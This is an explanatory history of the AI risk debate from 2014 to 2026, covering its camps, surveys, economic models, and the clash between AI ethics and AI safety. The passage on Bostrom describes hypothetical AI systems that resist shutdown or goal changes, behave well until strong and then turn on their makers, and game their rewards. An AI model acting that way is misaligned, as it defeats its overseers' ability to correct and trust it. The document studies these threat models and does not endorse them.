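# How the camps in the AI risk debate changed, 2014 to 2026

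## What divides the camps and how they can be counted

The debate over AI risk is about how much harm artificial intelligence could do, how likely the worst outcomes are, and what companies and governments should do about them. In 2014 it took place mostly among a small circle of philosophers and programmers, and few machine-learning researchers took the worst outcomes seriously. By 2026 it had reached the general public. That September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

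A camp in the AI risk debate is a loose group of people who tend to share allies, policy preferences and beliefs about AI risk. Camps have no formal membership, and many people hold a mixture of views that fits none of them. The two best-known camps are the AI ethics and AI safety research communities. AI ethics is concerned mainly with bias, accountability and other harms of systems already in use, and AI safety mainly with loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, treat the usual descriptions of these two camps as stereotypes and list many people who fit neither: security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, investors, and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little government restraint. They also found people on the political left and right on both sides of the argument about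 uncontrollable AI.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. A person's timelines are their forecast of when either will arrive. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, so two people who give different dates may only be using different definitions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", which is a much higher bar than ordinary competence.

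Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Bristow and colleagues object that the word makes this sound like lining up two well-defined things. They say it leaves open whose goals count and whether a system should follow what people say they want or what is good for them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish it from catastrophic risk, which they define as harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but from which civilisation could still recover. The Black Death was a catastrophe in this sense. Some AI ethics researchers use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular community, so two people can use the word in different senses without noticing.

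P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie's list of published estimates runs from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, is second lowest at under 0.01%. The figures are hard to compare because the term has no agreed definition or time limit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Lists also give different figures for the same person. Grey and Segerie have Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of machine learning, at 10% to 20%, while *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026)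 has him at 50%.

### Four questions

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Capability: how capable will AI become, and how soon?
2. Control: how likely are people to lose control of it?
3. Priorities: which harms deserve attention first?
4. Policy: what should companies and governments do?

On capability, the widest gap is between people who expect superintelligence within years and people who expect a powerful but ordinary technology. The fast forecasts usually depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The reasoning, as Amadori and colleagues explain it, is that once AI does most AI research, the supply of human experts no longer limits the pace, and a small lead over competitors can widen by itself. Adherents of what they call the replacement doctrine expect a less drastic outcome, in which AI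 may take over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all, while states, markets and ownership continue in recognisable form. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Field collected those answers by early 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

People who agree on how capable AI will become can still disagree on whether humans will control it. Amadori and colleagues find two doctrines among those who expect superintelligence soon. In the dominance doctrine, the system's operators keep control, and whoever builds it first gains overwhelming military and economic power. In the extinction doctrine, nobody keeps control, because the alignment problem will still be unsolved when the systems arrive. Field found a similar division in the survey answers. Respondents who saw future AIs as tools without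 goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. A second cluster expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) breaks such arguments into their premises, using guests' remarks on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. LeCun argued there that superintelligence would emerge gradually and that defences would keep up. For example, each person would have an AI assistant that filtered out AI-driven persuasion like spam. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after an existential failure. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about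 whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether other, well-behaved AIs could make a bad failure recoverable.

A person can answer the priorities question without settling the other two. Many AI ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people already hurt by biased or carelessly built systems. Many safety researchers reply that fixing those harms is futile if loss of control is ignored. The two groups disagree partly about how likely extinction or loss of control is. But Bristow and colleagues also see a difference in values, between protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and first helping those who bear most of the burden now. Members of the safety camp also disagree with each other about priorities. Some worry most about terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, others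 about systems with the wrong goals, and others about a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines.

On policy, Field offered respondents four positions on AGI: never build it, build it eventually but not soon, build it soon but not as fast as possible, or build it as fast as possible. Real policy programmes are more detailed and include licensing, liability for damage, limits on releasing models for download, and treaties. Still, Field's scale separates people reasonably well, and their answers to the other three questions do not determine their position on it. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world may want to win that race, or to negotiate a ban before any country wins it.

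Writers identify different camps depending on which of these questions they use. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, divides people by vocabulary into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The warriors talk of national security and competition with China. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares visions of the future and picks out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development halted or strictly regulated, the techno-optimists, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which defends the right of marginalised communities to refuse harmful systems. Amadori and colleagues use only capability and control, so AI ethics has no separate place in their scheme. Two of the four work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. An earlier version of their paper, *The three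 main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), acknowledges that some experts do not fit a single category.

Koçak and colleagues had several language models compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, made by guests on one podcast, and trace each disagreement to its root. About 40% of the roots were beliefs about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were judgements about what is desirable. The podcast leans towards science and technology, so it is a poor sample for the priorities question, where values matter most. If the finding held more widely, it would be good news, since evidence can in principle settle forecasts. But events are more likely to provide that evidence than argument is. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI. The worried side put the probability of existential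 catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion brought the two sides little closer.

### The same number and opposite policies

Sorting people by p(doom) can't replace the four questions, because Hinton and Elon Musk gave the same estimate but made opposite choices about whether to build AI. In April 2025 Hinton put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, called the figure a "wild guess" and said it was unfortunate that he agreed with Musk about it, as Nolan reported in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (2025). Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger and wanted the public to press governments to act. Musk had given the same range six months earlier, while raising billions of dollars for the AI company xAI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Elon Musk says there's a 10%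 to 20% chance* (2024). His stated reason was that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. The two men were closer on regulation, and both backed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024.

Neither man is necessarily confused, because different attitudes to risk are enough to make people disagree. The economist Charles Jones calculated how large that disagreement can be in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American today, v is about 6. Another year of AI brings an expected loss of 1% × v and a gain of 10%, so it is worth running until v reaches 10. As people grow richer, v rises because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

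Two people might accept all of this and differ only in how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's.

- For one of them v = 6 + ln c (economists call this log utility). It reaches 10 when c is about 55, which takes 40 years of growth. The total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three, and this person accepts it.
- The other is more averse to risk, with v = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 1.57, after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. This person then wants the AI switched off.

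Jones says the yearly risk is made up. If it were 2%, the cut-off for v would fall to 5, below v's current value, and both people would refuse to start. So the probability matters. But at 1%, one of them wants to run AI nearly nine times as long as the other, even though they agree completely about AI. The example also exposes a flaw in p(doom), which mixes a belief about machines with a guess about what people will do with them. If each expected to get their way, one would put the overall chance of doom at 33% and the other at 4%.

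People's positions depend as much on whose lives they count as on how they feel about risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, and counts only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom estimates that they might have 1,400 if a successful superintelligence cured ageing. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. At 15%, the middle of Hinton's and Musk's range, it would rise to 1,190 years. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent can accept the same 15% and want a very long delay, if the delay lowers the risk. Bostrom grants that the calculation leaves out important considerations. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds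 an accelerationist position in the paper and calls it "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### What the evidence can show

Six kinds of evidence bear on how large a camp is and who belongs to it. Each has at least one serious weakness.

- Public statements carry dates and names, but speakers choose them for an audience. Bristow and colleagues point out that talk of extinction can make a company's product look powerful, attract staff and investors, and steer regulators away from present harms.
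- Signatures on open letters tie many people to one text at one time. They commit the signers to very little: Musk signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause and was raising money for xAI the next year.
- Surveys reach people who never speak in public, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Field wrote to 1,090 people and heard from about one in ten.
- Co-authorship records what researchers do, whatever they say about each other, but someone has to label the authors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of collaborations at twelve conferences stayed within safety or within ethics. They assigned the labels by counting keywords, and just over half of the authors with two or more papers came out as mixed. Their percentages for the two fields and for the whole network fit together only if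 every link lies inside one field or between the two, so the calculation must either drop the mixed authors or put them on a side.
- Votes in a legislature have consequences, which makes them harder to fake. But a member votes on a whole bill, with party leaders watching, and may fear AI and still dislike the drafting.
- Campaign money shows how much a cause matters to its donors. It is a poor guide to numbers, because one rich donor can outspend thousands of small ones.

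### Three ways a camp can grow

A camp can grow because members of other camps convert, because newcomers join, or because the question being asked changes. Headcounts don't show which of these happened. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 100 fear losing control of AI. If another 1,000 people enter the field, 500 of them already worried, the worried share rises from 10% to 30% without anyone changing their mind.

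To show that people have switched camps, a study has to follow the same people over time, and even then a person's p(doom) may change without their switching camps. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks went from a p(doom) of 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023, according to Amadori and colleagues, but he was in the safety camp the whole time.

Changes in the question are the easiest to miss. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Those people would count as part of the safety camp if it were measured by the first statement, but not if it were measured by the second. The question can also change over a decade of public argument. A researcher who has always thought the danger real but distant might side with the worried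 on whether to fund safety research, but with their opponents on whether to stop training larger models.

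## The Bostrom–Yudkowsky school and its critics in machine learning, 2014 to 2017

In 2014 the debate was about whether the danger from AI deserved any research at all. Hardly anyone proposed to stop training AI systems. The central figures on the worried side were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who in 2000 had co-founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer and became a New York Times bestseller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Within a year, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced similar worries. Several prominent AI researchers replied that the three men, none of whom was an AI researcher, were too alarmed.

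### The argument of "Superintelligence"

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already set out the first two of the book's four steps. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a machine could plan far better than any person and have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

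Bostrom argues that a system could be brilliant at planning and still lack what it needs to grasp moral facts, even if some of those facts would move any fully rational being. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. His orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, not what engineers are likely to build, though he adds that a simple goal is probably easier to build in than human values.

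The second step is instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so a capable agent is likely to pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming smarter, improving its technology and acquiring resources. An agent can have reason to stay in existence even if it doesn't value its own survival. If it wants digits of pi calculated next year, it is more likely to succeed if it is still running then and nobody has changed its goal. It could therefore have reason to act against humans, who might try to shut it down or change its goal, and whose bodies contain matter it could use.

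A modest goal offers less protection than it seems to. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep spending resources on checking that it had made 32, as long as no other action had a higher expected payoff.

None of this would matter much if machines overtook people slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. The third step is therefore about speed. In the book, Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as the effort and skill that go into improving it, O, divided by how hard it is to improve, R:

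dI/dt = O / R

Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O rises in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and every doubling takes equally long. If R halves whenever I doubles, growth is proportional to I², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take six months and the third three months, and all the doublings after the first would fit inside the second year if no physical limit intervened. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and thinks a slow one, lasting decades, is the least likely. This is the most speculative of the four steps. Nobody had measured R, and the formula doesn't determine its value.

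The last step is the control problem, which is how the builders of a superintelligence could make sure that it does what they want. They could limit what it can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet, or try to shape its goals. Confinement has to hold against something cleverer than the people guarding it. Goals are hard to write down, and a system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin. The builders can't rely on testing either, because a system with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is still weak. Once it is strong enough, it could stop cooperating, which the book calls the treacherous turn. Bostrom had already warned in the 2012 paper that a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate only until it expected to calculate more of them by destroying humanity.

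Much of this was older than the book. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering papers on instrumental goals. The warning against picturing an AI as a kind of person came from Yudkowsky, who gave the example of pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a different evolutionary history would share the artist's tastes. Yudkowsky had also worked on how to give a machine human values. In 2004 he proposed that it should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and Bostrom examines that proposal at length. In 2008, when few other people were discussing the question, Yudkowsky defended the idea of a very fast takeoff against the economist Robin Hanson.

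### Ng, Brooks and LeCun

In Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, likened work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Critics of the book repeated the comparison for years. Ng argued that people might one day colonise and overcrowd Mars, which would be a serious problem, but that nobody could usefully work on it yet. He saw no path from the software that companies were shipping to anything dangerous. Translation systems, for example, had read far more text than a person could in a lifetime and still translated worse, so he thought human learning must work very differently.

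Ng's objection does not refute any of Bostrom's four steps. Ng talked about sentience and about software "turning evil", and Bostrom's argument requires neither. The objection is stronger as a point about urgency, because safety research done before anyone knows what AGI looks like may solve the wrong problem. But the worried side did not rely on an early date. Two people on that side wrote in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that they expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start anyway, because they thought the solution might take several decades.

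Ng softened his position somewhat within the year. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, the AI researcher Krakovna (2015) describes a panel that December at which Ng compared the risk to overpopulation, this time on Alpha Centauri, but agreed that someone should be working on long-term safety. He mainly argued that even the best forecasters can't see five years ahead. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, replied that in that case nobody could rule out general AI within 20 years. The following March, Fortune (2016) quoted Ng as saying he didn't object to committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

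Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought people who saw a machine do one thing well wrongly assumed it could do everything a person with that skill could do. *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (Brooks, 2015) describes a program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The same program might also label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby, and it would not help a robot work out where to hold the baby's bottle.

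That is a good reply to anyone who thought image recognition meant AGI was close, but Bostrom didn't think so. Brooks was less careful with his own forecast. He wrote in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that malevolent AI was most likely centuries away. In the same article, he cited a study of 95 past predictions, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that everyone was guessing, so his own dates were guesses too. Brooks (2017) noted that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Language models could do this within about five years.

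The 2017 essay also contains two objections to the argument itself. Brooks said that the paperclip machine could never exist, because a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that understanding people's wishes doesn't make a machine care about them. But Brooks's point is better read as one about engineering. If a machine gets its goals through the same understanding that makes it capable, one too literal-minded to grasp an instruction may also be too literal-minded to outwit anybody. The orthogonality thesis can't rule this out, because it doesn't cover what engineers will actually build.

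Brooks's other objection was that the future AI in these debates worked like magic. Whenever he doubted what it could do, people told him that he didn't understand how powerful it would be, a claim that no evidence could count against. This is a fair criticism of the third step, which depends heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, disputed the second step. He said in *Inside the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) that people do harm because they want to survive, reproduce and avoid pain, and that robots won't have a self-preservation instinct unless someone builds it in. Taken literally, this doesn't answer Bostrom, who had agreed that an AI might place no value on its own survival but argued that it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

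LeCun addressed that reason in a later exchange with Stuart Russell and others, collected in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that a robot that fetches coffee has no further use for survival once the coffee arrives, and that designers would put safeguards into its objective and keep a way of adding new ones when it misbehaved. The first point holds only if the robot treats the job as finished, unlike the agent that goes on counting its 32 paperclips. The other two depend on whether a capable system would let people edit its goals, and by Bostrom's reasoning it would have grounds to resist. LeCun was in effect treating the control problem as ordinary engineering. On the question site Quora he had accepted that catastrophe was possible but said that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen", according to City A.M.'s *Facebook's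 AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. He has broadly kept to that view since.

Ng disputed the urgency, LeCun disputed the argument, and Brooks disputed parts of both. Doubts about urgency seem to have been common among less famous researchers too. In a 2016 survey of the field, 63% of respondents rated work on the problem as less valuable than work on other problems, according to Slate Star Codex.

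### Two polls and two headlines

Both sides also claimed that the experts agreed with them. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll that they had run in 2012 and 2013, partly for use in Bostrom's book. They sent it to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) answered. The poll asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents then assumed that such machines would exist at some point and assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe.

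| Group | Answers (response rate) | Median year for even odds | Median year for 90% | Average chance of a bad outcome | Of which existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 35% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 19% | 6% |
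| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 31% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarized their survey of experts as even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, a nine in ten chance by 2075, and about a one in three chance that the outcome would be bad. The last figure is the average of the probabilities the experts gave, though people often misread it as the share who expected disaster. An expert who gave 31% thought a good or neutral outcome more than twice as likely as a bad one.

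Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Those people put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 22% on average, roughly three times the 7% given by the other two groups. The groups' median years for even odds were within a decade of each other. In calculating the dates, Müller and Bostrom left out everyone who ticked "never". For the 90% question that was one respondent in six, so 2075 is too early a date for the whole group.

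Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to see whether their views differed, but got only three more answers, too few to tell. The results also fit poorly with one part of Bostrom's own case, because respondents put only a 10% chance on superintelligence within two years of human-level machines, and the most-cited authors only 5%.

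Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence put one question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title for researchers with long records of important work. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the results from the 80 who replied:

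- in the next 10 years: none
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review's headline for his article was that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

The magazine then printed a rebuttal by the political scientist Dafoe and the computer scientist Russell, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's survey had never asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was counted among the unworried. They said the same figures would have supported a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

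They were right that the polls hardly conflict. Someone who gave the median answers of the most-cited authors would have put even odds on human-level machines by 2050, and then even odds on superintelligence within another 30 years. Etzioni's cut-off fell in 2041, so this person would have ticked "more than 25 years", and could also have put the chance of a bad outcome at 21%. The headlines differed because one was based on how bad things might get, while the other was based on when superintelligence would arrive and treated a distant date as meaning there was no danger.

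Dafoe and Russell also overstated their case. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors gave at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, but only 29 of those authors had replied, so "more than half" may mean 15 people. They also said little about the quarter of Etzioni's fellows who answered "never", a much larger share than in the earlier poll, though Etzioni's definition was also much more demanding. Etzioni replied that he still differed on many details but agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

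### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, brought Bostrom's circle together with researchers from universities and companies at a private meeting in Puerto Rico. The meeting led to an open letter whose signers asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid its pitfalls. LeCun signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind. Musk gave $10 million for research grants a few days later.

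The letter is weak evidence that any of them had adopted Bostrom's view. It didn't mention extinction, and the accompanying list of research topics ranged from driverless cars and unemployment to superintelligence. LeCun could sign it without retracting anything he had said about drives. It did show that leading researchers no longer minded having their names next to Bostrom's. At the conference where Ng spoke about Alpha Centauri, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety both overblown and underemphasised. Krakovna reports that his suggestions for research included systems that people can safely interrupt and a formal treatment of the thought experiments in *Superintelligence*.

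In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley did something close to that in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents and said that nobody needed extreme scenarios to take them seriously. Their running example was a cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room (side effects).
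- It gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts off its camera (reward hacking).
- It has to guess what its owner would want, because the owner can't check everything it does (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It applies in an office what it learned on a factory floor (distributional shift).

Reward hacking is the same problem as in Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into smiles, but on a scale that a graduate student could study by experiment. Machine-learning researchers could now work on part of the control problem without taking a position on takeoff or superintelligence.

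Few of the people who connected the two camps had changed their minds, because most were already worried about AI when they moved into machine learning. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry at the time. By July 2017 he was at OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others had launched at the end of 2015. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI's safety team was just him and Paul Christiano, another of the paper's authors, and that a third person was about to join.

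In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. Most dealt with matters such as transparency, privacy and shared prosperity. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition didn't lead them to cut corners on safety, a fear Amodei also raised on the podcast that summer. Another was that catastrophic and existential risks must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". LeCun and Hassabis were both able to sign because this wording let a person who thought the expected impact was close to zero support the principle without acting on it.

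## The division between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, 2018 to 2023

The researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 argued mostly about machines that did not exist yet. Another group was studying programs that companies and public agencies already used, and in February 2018 it held the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency at New York University's law school. The conference, now called FAccT, grew out of a machine-learning workshop. Its organisers expected over 450 people, including computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists, according to ACM FAccT (2018).

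### "Gender Shades"

The best-known paper from that meeting is a test of three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, ran products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They assembled the photographs themselves, because about 80% and 86% of the people in the two existing test sets they examined had lighter skin. The error rates in *Gender Shades* were:

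| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have advertised its program as 94% accurate even though it misjudged the gender of one in five darker-skinned women. The African photographs were often of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru also examined the South African photographs alone, which were of comparable quality. On these, Microsoft's program made no mistakes with men or lighter-skinned women but misjudged 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, since it may go together with facial shapes or styles of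 appearance that were rare in the training data.

Nobody can run a test like this on superintelligence. Bristow and colleagues record that ethics researchers later criticized the safety side for putting probabilities on catastrophes without evidence and never explaining how AI would cause one. The second criticism was unfair, because Bostrom had explained this at length. But he had no measurements from which anyone could calculate a probability.

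### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she, the linguist Emily Bender and others asked whether language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it, had become too big.

Part of their answer concerned the climate effects of training, which uses a lot of electricity. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may flood, to suffer the effects of training English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They cited an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training one model. That figure is a misleading guide to ordinary training because it included an automated search through many possible designs. Training Google's model BERT once produced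 about two-thirds of a tonne, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

Bender and colleagues also argued that text from the internet overrepresents young people, people in rich countries and people with dominant views, and that a collection of hundreds of gigabytes is too large for anyone to check. They recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

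They also argued that a language model has no access to meaning, because it is trained only on the forms of words. They called it a stochastic parrot, "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust the result too much. In one case they describe, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

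The claim about meaning mattered most for the later quarrel with the safety camp. If language models only recombine words, making them bigger won't produce superintelligence, and people who fear that it will have mistaken fluent text for understanding. The claim was a poor forecast of what the models could do, since "haphazardly" doesn't describe programs that now write working software and prove theorems. The points about bias and documentation don't depend on it, since a model that understood everything it read could still be prejudiced.

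On 2 December 2020, three months before the conference, Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. According to MIT Technology Review, Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper fell short of Google's standard for publication and that Gebru had said she would stay only if the company met several demands, which it refused to do. Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate her last day after she returned from holiday. Google cut off her work email before she got back.

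Dean complained that the draft left out recent work on energy efficiency and on reducing bias, and that Google had had only one day to review it. The paper had 128 references and the conference was going to review it anyway, though some of his criticism of the draft may have been fair. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his own papers for confidential material and never for their coverage of the literature. By 15 December, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against what they called "unprecedented research censorship" (MIT Technology Review, 2020). The published paper lists its fourth author, Margaret Mitchell, who had also led ethical AI research at Google, as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

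Bender told MIT Technology Review that she feared a chilling effect on the leading ethics researchers, many of whom worked at large technology companies because those companies had the money. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is independent of those companies.

### Institutions, money and vocabulary

An outsider could easily have missed the division. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. That autumn he said he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other" (Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

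The two groups had different intellectual backgrounds. Ethics researchers drew on law, critical theory and the social study of science. Many safety researchers came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and some were longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future. Roytburg and Miller's list of typical terms from safety surveys includes reward hacking, power-seeking and the shutdown problem, while their list from ethics surveys includes disparate impact, worker surveillance and digital colonialism.

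If a hiring program rejected qualified women, a safety researcher might ask what was wrong with the objective its designers gave it. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask why the employer automated hiring, whose past decisions the program had learned from, and how a rejected applicant could appeal.

Even the common labels, "near-term" for ethics and "long-term" for safety, caused offence. Bristow and colleagues point out that they can make one side sound short-sighted and the other wise. The labels were also inaccurate, since bias will be around for a long time and, as Häggström says, many safety researchers had come to expect the critical moment within a decade.

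Ethics researchers had their own conferences, while safety researchers mostly published at general machine-learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller classed 1,349 papers from FAccT and a similar conference on AI, ethics and society as relevant to either field, and 112 from the one conference they included for safety.

Funding is much harder to compare. The Musk Foundation gave about €3.5 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Sloan Foundation (2020) gave $20,000 to that year's fairness conference. These are single grants to very different recipients, and they don't include the salaries companies paid researchers in both fields. Ethics researchers generally thought the safety side was richer and better organised, but some on the safety side disputed this.

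### The charge of distraction and the reply to it

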